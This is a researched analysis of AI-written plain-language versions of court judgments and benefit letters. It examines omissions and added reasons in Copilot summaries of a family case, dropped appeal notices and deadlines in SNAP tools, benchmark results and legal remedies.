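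In the bullets, the mother also says that the father may have dropped B or knocked her head on the cot. Her evidence was that he had told her this (95), and the judge believed her (124). The bullet presents her report of his words as her own accusation. The parents still live in the same house, so this could cause trouble between them, although the mother also told the court that if she had not caused the injuries, he must have (86).

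Two other errors are probably harmless. In the bullet version, the injury happened "at home", but the judge found only that it happened in the parents' care and allowed for an unidentified event (113). In the prose version, the judge "listened to the doctors", but the medical experts gave written reports and did not come to court (11), which the parents would know because they were at the hearing.

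### What neither version mentions

A reader who had only the two AI versions would not notice that the following points are missing, because each version is coherent without them.

An English court can make a care order only if a child has suffered significant harm, or is likely to, and the cause is care that falls below what a parent can reasonably be expected to give. Lawyers call this test the threshold. Hesford found that the council had met it (142). This was the main legal result of the hearing, and it went against the parents.

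Neither version mentions it. The prose version even states that "The court has only decided what happened in the past", which is wrong because of the word "only". The parents would see one bad finding, several good ones and a case that carries on, and could reasonably think the hearing had ended in something like a draw. This is probably the worst omission, because it changes how the parents would understand the outcome.

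The versions also explain what the pool of perpetrators is, but not what follows from it. At the next stage, the court will treat B as at risk even though it cannot tell which parent caused the injury (71). The mother most needs to know this, because she wants B to come home to her (16). She may think she has been cleared because the judge could not blame her. Neither version includes the judge's view that she was unlikely to be responsible, and there is a case for leaving it out. It might comfort her, but it could also make her think she was no longer in the pool, and it might set the father against her.

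The council's plan for B is adoption without direct contact, and it has already applied for the order it needs to place her with a new family (15). The guardian, who represents B's interests, agrees with the plan (18). In the prose version, B's future "could include returning to her parents or living somewhere else". This wording is gentler, and it is accurate because the judge has not yet decided B's future. The parents already knew adoption was possible, because both had asked for direct contact if the court approved it (16, 17).

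Even so, this fact is why the next hearing matters. "Living somewhere else" could mean a grandparent's house or another year in foster care, and a parent who understood it that way would have less reason to keep appointments, accept help or ask a lawyer what could still be done. The version could have said what the council wants and then that the judge has not decided, as it does with the parents' own wishes and accounts.

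The judge's most useful message to the parents may be in paragraph 116. She thought it more likely than not that the parent responsible had not given a full or accurate account, out of fear, panic, shock or shame as well as their cognitive limitations. Both AI versions describe the parents as trying to be honest but sometimes confused. The judge wrote something close to that about each parent, but she also accepted that some of the inaccuracies may have been deliberate (114). She was not satisfied that they amounted to deliberate fabrication, and she rejected the council's theory that the parents had planned a deception together (115). The next stage of the case was still to come, so a parent who knew more could have told a solicitor, but neither version gives them any reason to think that the judge was waiting to hear it.

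Both AI versions also leave out the council's failings. The social worker's evidence showed that the council had not reassessed the parents for nine months and had not followed the guidance on working with parents who have learning difficulties (84). The court had planned to decide B's future at the same hearing, but it had to drop that part because the council had not followed the guidance and because the care plan did not deal properly with contact after adoption (140). By then the case was in its 64th week, against a target of 26 (137). The versions' only reference to the council's side is that the family had help and support from professionals.

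Hesford left these matters for a later judgment, so a summary of her findings on the injury could fairly leave out the details. But parents who read that they had support, and that the case is not finished, may well conclude that the delay is their fault. They would also miss a point in their favour, since the quality of the support they received is relevant to whether they could care for B with better help.

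None of the three texts mentions a right to appeal. The word "appeal" occurs in the judgment only in references to the Court of Appeal and its decisions, so Copilot had no appeal notice to leave out and could only have added one from another source. Each parent had a legal team to advise on any right to appeal, whereas recipients of benefit letters usually do not have one.

### Why the lawyers still found them useful

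All the advocates agreed that the versions were "immensely useful". Their view carries some weight because they included the barristers for both parents, who had sat through the hearing and had good reason to object to any sentence that harmed their clients. The judge also intended the intermediaries to use the versions in discussions. There, a short text works as an agenda, and someone who knows the case can add the word "adoption" and see how the parent reacts.

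A father with the reading comprehension of a seven- or eight-year-old would not have read 145 paragraphs that discuss case law and four medical experts. Without the AI versions, he would have depended entirely on what people told him and what he could remember of it.

But the advocates' praise was about usefulness, and it doesn't show that anyone compared the findings line by line. People who know a judgment well tend to fill gaps in a summary without noticing them. A barrister who reads that the case will now move to the welfare stage knows that the council has met the threshold, but the mother does not. The parents also keep the paper when the intermediary is no longer there to explain it.

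The parents could also get different accounts of the judgment if they use different versions. The Transparency Project suggested that there might be two versions because the parents have different reading ages, though it also thought the judge might simply have been experimenting. If the mother kept the prose and the father the bullets, only she would have a reason for the finding of poor care. He would also read that she had accused him, which her version leaves out.

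Public reactions were warm. In Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first*, Jackie O'Sullivan of the learning disability charity Mencap welcomed the use of AI to help people understand complex information, and Paul Magrath, a trustee of the Transparency Project, expected courts to use it more widely. The Law Gazette called the judgment one of the first on record to be explicitly written in part with AI. None of these reports compares the versions with the judge's findings, though the Transparency Project pointed out that a human has to check the output. It thought the judge should make and check the summary rather than leave others to put the judgment through their own AI tools, and it found the bullets more useful for reference than for reading from start to finish.

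In *AI in the family courts*, julia507, a family lawyer who writes on Substack, argued that this use of AI worked because the tool only helped communicate a decision that a human had already made and took responsibility for. That is right about who decided the case, but people act on a decision as they understand it, and here the communication gave the mother a criticism that the judge had declined to make.

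### Judges who wrote the simple version themselves

English family judges were writing for parents and children well before Copilot. In 2016 Mr Justice Peter Jackson kept a judgment as short as he could so that a mother and her older children could follow it. Pink Tape's *Jackson's Thriller* (2016), a family barrister's blog post, praised the judgment but noted that it wasn't short. Stalford and Hollingsworth (2020), in *This case is about you and your future*, counted only a handful of child-friendly judgments in the UK and treated the form of a decision as part of a child's access to justice. The Judiciary of England and Wales now supports the practice with *Writing to children* (2025), a toolkit with sample wording from judges' earlier letters and a list of published judgments to learn from.

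The best-known example is a letter to a 14-year-old boy who wanted to move to Scandinavia with his father. In *Re A*, Jackson (2017) told the boy, whom he called Sam, that the answer was no, and that he thought Sam had brought the case mainly to show his father how much he loved him. The letter is friendly but includes all the hard parts. It sets out the orders, including a deadline for the father to say in writing whether he is leaving, a timetable of visits if he goes, and another if he stays. It also explains that nobody may bring a new case about Sam before September 2019 without a judge's permission.

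The letter was the judgment, so there was no other version whose meaning could differ from it. The same is true of a 2018 decision by Deputy District Judge Lucy Reed, who wrote all 12 pages in "simple words" for a father with a mild learning disability. The Law Gazette reported that she used headings such as "who is everybody" and "what does everyone say", and told the parents that the problems were so serious that she had to make the orders.

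The closest match to the Copilot versions is an annex that His Honour Judge Dancey wrote in 2017 for two parents, one of whom had a learning disability. Suesspicious Minds' *Learning disabilities* (2018), a post by a local authority lawyer, reprints it in full. Its 16 short numbered paragraphs cover the kinds of point that Copilot dropped. Dancey told the parents that the council wanted to place two of their children for adoption, and that this would end their ties and contact with the children, who "would become members of a new family". He also told them where the council had fallen short, writing, "I agree the local authority could have done this better." He then explained that better support would not have changed the result, because the children would have had so many carers that they would not know who their main one was.

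The comparison is not quite fair to Copilot, because Dancey was making the final decision and could hardly have left adoption out, while Hesford had put that question off. Dancey also condensed heavily. In the full judgment he criticises the council for having no protocol, for unacceptable delays and for putting the family through five social workers, but in the annex he reduces this to a few sentences about training and support. However, he knew which of his findings the parents would have to live with, and he kept them.

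People who summarise judgments for a living make similar omissions. An earlier Transparency Project commentary on Dancey's case found that some news reports mentioned his criticism of the council's support, but none of the reports it covered made clear his ruling that better support would not have been a solution. Some readers worried that the court had taken the children for lack of help. The commentary suggested putting the easy version at the top of a judgment, because in this case it came after 253 paragraphs.

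Hesford could have filled the worst gaps in Copilot's text by adding a few sentences in the same style: "The judge decided that the council has passed the first test for a care order. The council wants B to be adopted by a new family. The judge has not decided about that yet. The judge thinks one of you may know more about what happened. You can talk to your solicitor about it."

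## Appeal rights and deadlines

Most people who receive a benefit letter, unlike the parents in *Re B*, have no lawyer to tell them about appeals. A plain-language version that leaves out the appeal notice can leave them thinking the decision is final.

### Why appeal notices drop out

A plain-language version of a decision can easily leave out the notice of appeal rights. Agencies put the same wording in every letter, which makes it look like padding, and it usually comes at the end or on the back. An explanation of the decision seems complete without the notice, so it is an obvious thing to cut when a model has to keep its answer short.

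All of this is plausible, but little of it has been measured. Propel listed lost standard wording among the risks of its letter explainer, but did not count how often the tool dropped any. In its 2014 guide, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service warned states that clients might miss an instruction on page two or three and that most people do not know their appeal rights, but this is design advice about human readers. Fox and colleagues measured how often AI judges overlook a missing fact, which explains why a lost appeal notice can get past a check but not why a model drops it. Anyone who runs such a tool could easily test this by moving the appeal paragraph to the top of some letters, lifting the length limit for others, and counting how many versions keep the appeal right, the deadline and the address.

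### Germany's one-year rule

Under Section 58 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO), the time limit for an appeal, usually one month, starts only when the authority has told the person, in writing or electronically, which remedy is available, which authority or court to go to, where it is, and how long they have. If the authority omits this notice or gets it wrong, the person has one year from receiving the decision. The one-year limit does not apply if force majeure prevented them from acting in time, or if the authority told them in writing that no challenge was possible.

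German courts also treat a notice as incorrect if it is likely to mislead readers about the conditions for a challenge and so deter them from bringing one, or from doing so on time or in the right form. Authorities have a strong interest in getting the text right, because an error can leave the decision open to challenge for a year. *Rechtsbehelfsbelehrung*, the Bavarian officials' guidance on appeal notices, recommends including a notice even in decisions where the VwGO does not require one.

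A wrong notice is hard to repair afterwards. In VGH München (2024), Bavaria's highest administrative court considered a lower court that had put a wrong appeal notice in its judgment and then corrected it. It ruled that the shorter time limit for appealing starts only if the court serves the whole corrected judgment again. The ruling concerned a court's notice rather than an agency's, but it suggests that an authority could not start the shorter time limit by sending out an accurate plain-language version later.

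Austrian law is less generous. Someone who received no appeal notice has only the ordinary statutory period to appeal (JUSLINE, *§ 61 AVG*).

### The deadlines for food benefits

SNAP households have two appeal deadlines. Under section 273.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a household can request a hearing about any agency action or loss of benefits in the previous 90 days. To keep its old benefit until the decision, it must request the hearing within the notice period, which can be as short as 10 days from the date the agency mails the letter, according to eCFR's *Notice of adverse action*. State of Connecticut policy, for example, gives households 10 days. The household must also still be within its certification period, the time for which the agency has approved it.

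| What the household wants | When it has to ask | If it asks later |
|---|---|---|
| Its old benefit until the hearing decision | Within the notice period, at least 10 days | The cut takes effect, unless the household had good cause for the delay |
| A hearing about a refusal, cut or termination | Within 90 days | The agency can refuse a hearing, but must treat the request as one to restore lost benefits |
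| A hearing about its current level of benefits | At any time in the certification period | Only the 90-day rule is left |

A plain-language version that kept the 90-day deadline but dropped the shorter one would look complete. The reader would still get a hearing, but the state has up to 60 days to hold it and decide, and the hypothetical household would be $123 a month short while it waited.

Other details are just as easy to narrow by accident. A household can request a hearing by telephone, in person or in writing, because any clear statement that it wants to appeal counts. A model that changed "you can ask for a hearing" to "you must write to us" would narrow that right, even though the reader might find the second sentence clearer. The agency must also help with the request if asked. If the household leaves the question about continued benefits blank on the form, the agency must assume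 that it wants them. If the household then loses the appeal, the agency must claim back the extra money.

The federal paragraph on time limits does not give people who received a defective notice extra time to appeal, as the German one-year rule does. Some states add their own protection. Massachusetts allows 120 days instead of 90 when the agency sent no notice, according to Mass Legal Services' *How much time do I have to ask for a fair hearing*. Propel points out that a defective notice can by itself be grounds for winning an appeal, though that helps only people who know they can appeal.

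### When only the AI version is wrong

If an authority sends an AI version instead of the official text, the ordinary rules for notices apply to that version. A SNAP letter that left out the right to a hearing would be inadequate under the federal regulation. A German decision without a correct appeal notice could be challenged for a year.

The law is less clear when the authority sends both versions. The closest cases concern translations for asylum seekers, and the courts have differed. In VwGH (2001), an appeal notice was correct in German, but its translation gave too long a deadline. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the translation error was enough to trigger the rule on overlong deadlines, so an appeal filed within the longer period is in time.

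In VfGH (1995), by contrast, Austria's Constitutional Court refused to excuse an asylum seeker's late complaint, even though the authority had not translated the note about complaining to that court. The judges regarded the note as a formality, so the case may have little bearing on ordinary appeal notices. In *Eilantrag nach Ablauf der einwöchigen Antragsfrist* (2020), the administrative court in Ansbach, Germany, held that the German-language notice determines when the time limit starts, although the authority must also attach a translation.

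A plain German version beside a formal German notice is not quite a translation. A reader misled by it would have a better argument than an asylum seeker in Ansbach, because both texts would be in the language of the proceedings and come from the authority. The Bavarian guidance allows agencies to add information to an appeal notice but urges caution, because an addition can make the notice incorrect. An AI explanation on the same sheet could make a correct notice incorrect in this way.

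If the plain-language version comes from a private app or chatbot, the deadline very probably runs as usual, because the authority sent a correct notice and had no part in the other text. In Germany, a person who misses the deadline through no fault of their own can ask for the case to be reopened, but must do so within two weeks after the obstacle ends. In SNAP, a household with good cause for missing the short deadline gets its old benefit back. It is uncertain whether trusting an app would qualify under either rule. Someone who had the right date on paper would find it hard to show that they were not at fault, though it might help if they could not read the official letter.

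In August 2025, Australia's Fair Work Commission refused extra time to a worker who had used ChatGPT to prepare his claim, as reported in HCAMag's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim*. He had filed almost two and a half years after his job ended, and according to Fair Work Mate (2025) he blamed the delay on not knowing his rights and on fear of retribution. The case therefore did not test what happens to someone who misses a deadline because an AI-written version of a decision misstated it.

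### Propel's letters, prompt and test questions

Propel started with letters that SNAP recipients had posted online because they could not understand them. One person thought they would lose their benefits unless they found a job at once, but the letter only described the programme's work rules. Another wanted to know why their benefit had fallen. A third had a form refusing expedited (fast-track) benefits. The form had several blocks of text, but only the ticked one applied, and it meant the person would get ordinary SNAP benefits.

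A tool can make each of these letters less frightening and still leave out something the reader could use. "You will get regular SNAP" is an accurate and kind summary of the third letter, but it omits that a state must offer a meeting, normally within two working days, to anyone who wants to contest a refusal of expedited benefits. A person with no food in the house may need that meeting more than the reassurance. The person whose benefit fell could send in missing documents, ask informally for a review of the calculation, or request a hearing, and Propel itself lists all of these options.

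The prompt had no instruction about appeals, deadlines or continued benefits. It told the model to act as a legal aid attorney and give a short, two-part answer on how important the letter was and what the user should do, "if anything". It also told the model to remember that the user had a lot to manage and to inform them "without overwhelming them". An appeal is optional, so a model that follows this prompt well has a reason to leave it out. The USDA guide recommends that a letter answer the question "What if I disagree?", and that question would be easy to add to the prompt.

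The first of Propel's two published outputs, about the missed interview, listed calling to reschedule as the only thing the user needed to do. Propel doesn't mention an appeal paragraph in its description of the letter, so leaving appeals out may have been correct.

The second output, about the Texas termination letter, listed four suggestions: read the notice again, call the caseworker, gather documents, and then, "likely", appeal. It gave no deadline and did not mention that appealing quickly might keep the benefits going. Someone who followed the list in order could miss the short deadline before reaching the last item. These two examples cannot show how common the problem is.

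Dave Guarino then wrote Propel's three-part series *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, about testing models on SNAP questions. He asked models many questions himself, noted the good and bad answers, and turned what he learned into 25 published test cases. Some have a fixed answer that software can check, such as the name of a state's benefits website. For others, a second model grades the answer against a written criterion.

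In one test case, a user has received a letter refusing SNAP because their income is too high, and asks "What are ALL my options?" The answer passes if it mentions an appeal or a fair hearing. This is a useful minimum, but it is easy to meet because the question explicitly asks for every option, whereas the Texas user asked only whether they would still get their June and July benefits. An answer could also pass with the wrong deadline or none. The model isn't given the letter, so the case tests general knowledge of appeals, not whether a simplified letter keeps its appeal notice.

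In another case, someone asks what to do about a letter on $3,000 in overpayments. The only criterion is that the answer be at a sixth-grade reading level, so a model could tell the person to pay the full amount at once, without mentioning that they can dispute it, and still pass.

Propel reported that seven models passed between 48 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) and 80 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the 25 cases. It did not give separate results for the appeal question. All seven models are now old. Willison (2025) was already using the third part of the series to explore the testing software in April 2025, in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals*.

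Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* reports randomised tests of two tools for users whose monthly deposit had not arrived. About 1,300 Californians used a step-by-step form, and about 1,000 people nationwide used an AI chat assistant. Compared with control groups, users got their benefits back somewhat sooner, and more of them got them back within the same month. Propel called the gains modest and gave no figures for them.

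The tools steered people towards simple fixes, such as filing a late report instead of making a new application. When paperwork is the problem, a simple fix is usually better than a hearing. But neither test covered explanations of letters, and the results do not show whether anyone with a good case against the agency missed a chance to appeal.

### When the decision omits the right

Sometimes the original decision has no appeal notice. The model could add one from its training data, and it might get the 90-day rule right because that rule is the same across the country. But other details the reader needs, such as the length of the notice period or the address, are often local. Propel reported that most models Guarino tried in February 2025 gave the previous year's income limits because their training data predated the latest change.

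*Public Benefits Bench*, from the testing company Vals AI, has more recent results. It contains 459 SNAP scenarios with an average of seven criteria each for a good answer, and SNAP policy experts validated the criteria. The published scores are the share of criteria that a model meets on 230 of the scenarios. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the 50 models with 76.93 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90, and the lowest score was 41.41. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63, about ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

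These scores come from conversations in which the model could search the web and ask questions of a simulated client. A tool that rewrites a letter in one go usually does neither. In June 2026 Vals AI tested 12 models, which averaged 58.4 per cent with search and conversation and 28.2 per cent without either. The best model without them reached 37.9 per cent. The lower scores partly reflect missing facts, because the client supplied personal details only during the conversation. The test also covers much more than appeals. Questions about refusals had the lowest average of any topic, 41.2 per cent even with search and conversation, but there were only three of them. The scores also depend on an AI judge, which agreed with a human expert on about 81 per cent of criteria.

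Even the best current score would be too low for a deadline that someone will act on without checking. Extra searching also takes time and money. Claude Opus 5 took about half an hour and $3.95 per question, although some models that scored within ten points of it cost less than ten cents.

A model that adds appeal information missing from the original letter can do harm even when it states the usual rule correctly. If the letter omitted the right to a hearing, the omission may help the reader's case, and in Germany it extends the deadline from one month to a year. A plain-language version that adds "You have one month to appeal" without flagging the addition would lead that reader to think they had eleven months less than they do. It would also hide the defect from a legal aid worker who saw only that version.

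If a decision letter does not explain how to appeal, it is better to tell the reader that and then add advice that is clearly separate from the letter's content. For example, the plain-language version could read, "This letter does not explain how to challenge the decision. You may still be able to. The time limit may be short, so contact the benefits office or free legal help today." The version should not promise a right to appeal, because some decisions are final.

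In a sample conversation from Vals AI, a client asked when Missouri would remove unused benefits from their card. The model found two possible federal rules, told the client it could not confirm which one the state used, and advised them to plan around the stricter one. The same approach suits an appeal deadline that a model cannot confirm.

### Copying, templates and lookups

The simplest safeguard is to copy the appeal notice word for word, without running it through a model. Propel did something similar during the US government shutdown, when SNAP recipients did not know whether their November benefits would arrive. Guarino's *Getting official state updates to 370,000 SNAP recipients during the shutdown* describes how software checked state websites every hour and a model separated real changes from formatting changes. A staff member then reviewed each change and copied the state's own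 words into the app, so recipients never read text written by the model. Similarly, Maryland has a file on its website that instructs AI systems not to paraphrase emergency alerts, according to Vals AI.

Copying the appeal notice word for word keeps every condition, and a program can check that the copy matches the original character by character. But copying also repeats any mistakes. In VG München's *Fehlerhafte Rechtsbehelfsbelehrung im Asylfolgeverfahren (Unzulässigkeitsentscheidung)* (2026), the official notice gave an asylum seeker one week to sue when a different time limit applied. The court held the notice defective, though the claimant still lost the case. An app that copied this notice would have repeated the wrong deadline, but the reader would have had the authority's exact words to show a court. The bigger drawback is that the copied text is as hard to read as the original.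 Software also has to find all the text to copy, and some agencies scatter telephone numbers and instructions around the letter.

An authority can solve the reading problem with a fixed template. Lawyers and plain-language editors write the appeal text once, and the authority's system adds it after the model has finished. Bavaria publishes such templates. *Rechtsbehelfsbelehrungsmuster 1a* is for decisions where the person can choose between objecting to the authority and going straight to court. It includes the one-month limit and has blanks for names and addresses. For SNAP, the questions listed in the USDA guide would make a good outline. They cover what a hearing is, when and how to ask for one, the deadline, what happens to benefits in the meantime, and free legal help.

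A template is safe only if the system picks the right one. Bavaria has separate texts for decisions addressed to one person and to several people, and the guidance generally rules out combining them because readers would have to work out which part applied to them. Agencies must also delete the line about court fees when the court charges none. The case system already has the facts needed for these choices, but the letter lacks some of them, so a model that has only the letter should not make the choices.

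Outside companies usually cannot use templates, because they handle letters from many agencies and lack the case file. When a letter omits the right to appeal, their software could insert fixed text from a dated table of hearing rules for each state and type of decision, which a person has checked against the regulations. Frontline Q, an assistant for SNAP families in Arizona, Texas and Alaska, already uses federal, state and local regulations, according to ABA Journal's *Nonprofit, legal automation company design new AI tool to protect public benefits*. But a model that reads regulations and writes its own answer can still misstate them. Fixed text avoids that, though someone has to update the table whenever a rule changes.

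The remedies work well together. An agency can use its template, and a company can copy the notice, or use a lookup if the letter has no notice. Text from a lookup needs a label showing that it did not come from the letter and when someone last checked it. A company that copies the notice can also put a short sentence above the official wording, such as "You can challenge this decision, and if you ask before 1 April you keep your current benefit until the hearing." That sentence contains a deadline and a condition, so a person should check it against the notice before it goes out, or software should build it from dates the agency supplies.

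## Reasons the decision did not give

Copying the appeal notice into a plain-language version protects the reader's deadline, but the reader also needs the authority's real reason to decide what to argue. If the version gives a reason the decision doesn't support, the reader can arrive at a hearing with the wrong evidence, even when the outcome, amounts and dates are correct.

### How a model comes to add a reason

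A model sometimes adds a reason that the decision did not give. Officials often put a fact next to an outcome without explaining how the two connect. Suppose a housing office writes, "We asked for your payslips on 3 June. You cannot get Housing Benefit from 1 July." A model might turn this into "You cannot get Housing Benefit because you did not send your payslips." Nothing in the letter shows that the payslips never arrived. The office may have received them and found that the household earns too much. In that case, a reader who posts a second set loses time they needed for an appeal.

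A model can also add the usual reason for a refusal when the decision gave none. For example, it might rewrite "You do not meet the conditions for this disability benefit" as "Your condition is not serious enough for this disability benefit." Most such refusals probably are about the applicant's health, but this hypothetical applicant was refused because they had not lived in the country long enough. They will ask a doctor for a letter when they need old tenancy agreements. These guesses are hard to catch because they are often right. Someone who checks twenty versions against the case files may find twenty correct guesses and conclude that the tool is safe, although the model had no basis for any of them.

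A plain-language version of a tribunal decision or judgment can present a party's argument as the authority's finding. Take this passage: "The landlord argues that Ms Shah caused the damp by keeping her windows shut. We award her £400 of the £900 she claims, because she did not report the damp until March." A careless version would be "You get £400 and not £900 because you kept your windows shut." Ms Shah might then appeal against a finding that nobody made, or accept the blame and give up a good argument about when she reported the damp. Copilot made a similar error when it altered a reason in *Re B*.

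The instructions people give make all three errors more likely because they ask the model to explain, and an explanation without a reason looks unfinished. The pressure to add a reason is strongest when the decision gives the least detail, as with Rhode Island's notice about the bank account. Checking the plain-language version against a list of the decision's content units will not catch an added statement, because every unit on the list can still be present and correct. Finding it requires checking each statement in the version against the decision.

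Asking whether the reasoning makes sense can favor invented reasons. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on using models to extract the reasoning from judgments, has annotators judge, among other things, whether the extracted steps lead to the conclusion. That is a fair question about a legal argument, but an invented reason would pass easily because it is there to support the conclusion. For citations, the same guide has annotators compile their own list before they look at the model's, and this would work for reasons too.

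### Why courts hold authorities to the reasons they gave

People who appeal respond to the authority's stated reasons, so a reader who has been given the wrong reason prepares the wrong case. Courts in the United States and England also limit how far an authority can change its reasons once someone has challenged the decision. The two leading cases did not involve simplified decisions, but they are relevant to the effect of adding a reason.

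In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on a ground the agency had not used. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had refused to let a utility company's managers exchange preferred shares they bought during the company's reorganisation for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It relied on what it took to be settled court-made rules about managers' duties, but the Court found that those rules did not go so far. In court the Commission also pointed to its own experience of reorganisations, but it had not based the order on that experience. It then reconsidered and reached the same result with its own reasoning. The managers lost when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947, but the rule had let them argue against the agency's real grounds.

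The Supreme Court applied the same idea in 2020 to the government's attempt to end protection from deportation for people who had come to the country as children. The Department of Homeland Security had given a short explanation in 2017, and a new secretary added further reasons the next year. The Court held that an agency may elaborate on its original reasons for a decision but must make a new decision if it wants to rely on new ones.

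The English case *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995) involved a letter more like the ones most people receive. A family had left Greece and asked the council for housing. The council refused because it found that they had made themselves homeless intentionally. Its letter explained that it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed them in Greece. When the family went to court, the housing officer swore a statement giving a reason that did not depend on whether the harassment had happened. The Court of Appeal set the decision aside. It accepted that later evidence can clarify the reasons in a letter and occasionally correct them, for example where someone left words out by mistake, but it would not normally let an authority replace its reasons with different ones.

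Rules about later reasons matter most when a court reviews whether a decision was lawful. In many benefit appeals, the tribunal looks at the whole case again and can uphold a refusal on a new ground, provided that the person has a fair chance to answer it. In those appeals, an unsupported reason in the plain-language version does its harm earlier, when the reader decides which papers to collect and whether to appeal. A false reason may be more convincing than the true one if it is stated more clearly, and rules about later reasons don't help someone who decides not to appeal because of it.

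### Whether an enclosed explanation becomes part of the reasons

*Ermakov* concerned a reason given after the decision. An AI version sent with the decision is harder to classify, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

One argument for treating the explanation as part of the reasons is that the authority sent both documents on the same day to tell one person why it had refused them. That person can't be expected to know that an official wrote one and software wrote the other. If the authority sends the plain page because people cannot follow the formal one, the plain page is the only statement of reasons many readers can understand. An authority could also argue that *Ermakov* does not apply, because the explanation came with the decision and nobody made it up afterwards for a court.

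However, a reason is a ground on which somebody decided. The model wrote its text after the official had finished the decision, so if no official read that text, no official adopted a ground that appears only there. An authority that used the plain-language version to supply reasons missing from its decision letter would be justifying the decision afterwards, even though it posted both together. *Chenery* also supports this view, because the question there was what the agency had actually relied on.

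Courts already issue summaries that they keep separate from their reasons. The official summary of a US Supreme Court opinion, the syllabus, carries a note that it is not part of the opinion. The note cites a 1906 case in which a party had relied on the summary of an earlier ruling. The Court replied that its reporter had written the summary and had misread the decision. UK Supreme Court press summaries carry a similar note. But lawyers can check the full opinion. A line such as "if this page differs from the letter, the letter applies" puts the risk of an error on a benefit claimant who has the page because they could not read the letter.

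The most defensible rule is that an authority should not be able to defend its decision with a reason found only in the AI version, because no decision maker relied on it. A reader misled by that reason should get more time or a chance to send the right evidence. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court did something comparable in the case of the mistranslated appeal deadline. If the official letter gave a good reason, a bad one in the AI version would probably not invalidate the whole decision.

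If an official reads and approves the plain-language version before it goes out, that mostly settles whether its reasons count as the authority's, because the authority has adopted the wording. But approval also makes a careless check more harmful, since the approved text could contradict the letter in court. If a private app wrote the explanation, there is little doubt that the authority's reasons are the ones in its letter, and the reader bears all the consequences of a mistake.

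### Comparing model and human summaries of Supreme Court opinions

Most studies count wrong facts or missing content, so it is hard to tell how often models add reasons. *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025), one of the more careful comparisons, pairs 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their syllabuses. Lawyers employed by the Court write these summaries and the justices approve them, so they are among the best human benchmarks available in law.

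In the part of the study that bears on reasons, second- and third-year law students read 57 opinions covering 33 cases. After each opinion, they read five summaries of it without being told where the summaries came from. People wrote three of them: the syllabus, a summary from the commercial service Westlaw and one from Oyez, a free site for the general public. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the fourth, and Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on thousands of syllabuses, wrote the fifth. The students ranked the summaries for relevant content, irrelevant content, clarity and legal style, and counted the false facts in each.

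The students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, especially for clarity, and found about as many factual errors in them as in the syllabuses and the Oyez summaries. They reported at least one error in roughly a fifth of the Mistral summaries. The researchers then compared the flagged summaries with the opinions. According to one flagged Mistral summary, a federal trial court had ruled for a prisoner and struck down Texas's death penalty scheme, but the court had rejected every ground he raised.

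GPT-4 Turbo's errors were subtler, but one of them was a reason the Court did not give. The case concerned a state law against altering the American flag. According to the summary, the Court "rejected" the state's interest in preserving the flag as a pure national symbol. In the opinion, the Court assumed for the sake of argument that this interest was valid and still found the law unconstitutional as applied to the man's conduct. The outcome is the same, but the summary presents as rejected an argument that the Court left open.

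A student who counts false facts may not count a false reason, because the outcome, the parties and the law can all be right. The study's error counts are therefore probably weaker evidence about added reasons than they seem. The study is also small. If a model added a reason to one summary in a hundred, the chance of this happening at least once in 33 summaries would be about 28 per cent. Errors at that rate would matter to an agency that sends thousands of letters.

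A model is less likely to invent reasons when it simplifies a Supreme Court opinion, which states its reasons at length, than when it simplifies a one-line benefit refusal. In this respect, Supreme Court opinions are an easier test than benefit letters.

### Summaries written for one side

Plain-language tools usually write for the person who won or lost. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested how models summarise a judgment from a particular person's point of view. The study used 200 German-language rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private-law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised each ruling four times. In criminal cases, they wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no role. In private-law cases, lawyers for the two sides replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

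Another model, GPT-4o, listed the facts and pieces of legal reasoning in each ruling. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then labelled each item as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side, and checked whether its meaning appeared in each summary. The summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes contained fewer of the court's facts than the judge's summaries or the neutral ones. The pattern for reasoning was less consistent.

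The measured slant was small. For each summary, Cho and colleagues subtracted the share of unfavourable items it included from the share of favourable ones. On facts in criminal cases, with GPT-4o as evaluator, the defence summaries scored 0.012, meaning they kept favourable facts about one percentage point more often than unfavourable ones. The neutral summaries, prompted only by a request to summarise the judgment, scored 0.047. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it is odd for these to favour the defendant more than the defence summaries did. On reasoning, the summaries for every role leaned against the defendant, by 0.093 for the prosecutor and 0.025 for the defence. For many of these scores, the variation across model combinations was as large as the score itself.

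Three human annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much stronger slant in summaries of ten rulings. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. The sample was small, and the annotators' agreement was moderate for criminal cases (0.47, where 1 is perfect) and only fair for private ones (0.28).

The method may explain the gap between the two results. The automatic check covered only which of the court's own facts and reasons survived in the summary, so it could not detect anything the model had added. The prompts for the defence and for the private-law lawyers included an instruction to anticipate likely counterarguments and refute them. A model that followed this instruction would have added arguments the court never made, and human readers would have noticed the advocacy. Cho and colleagues did not count such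 additions, so their study cannot show how common they were.

Propel's prompt for explaining SNAP letters also gave the model the role of a legal aid attorney, though it did not ask for counterarguments. An attorney's advice properly includes arguments that are not in the letter. But if the model mixes these with the agency's reasons, a reader cannot tell that "the office refused you because your income is too high" is the agency's reason and "the office probably counted your son's wages" is the model's guess. The guess may be more useful to the reader, as long as they know it is a guess.

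### Older models and current ones

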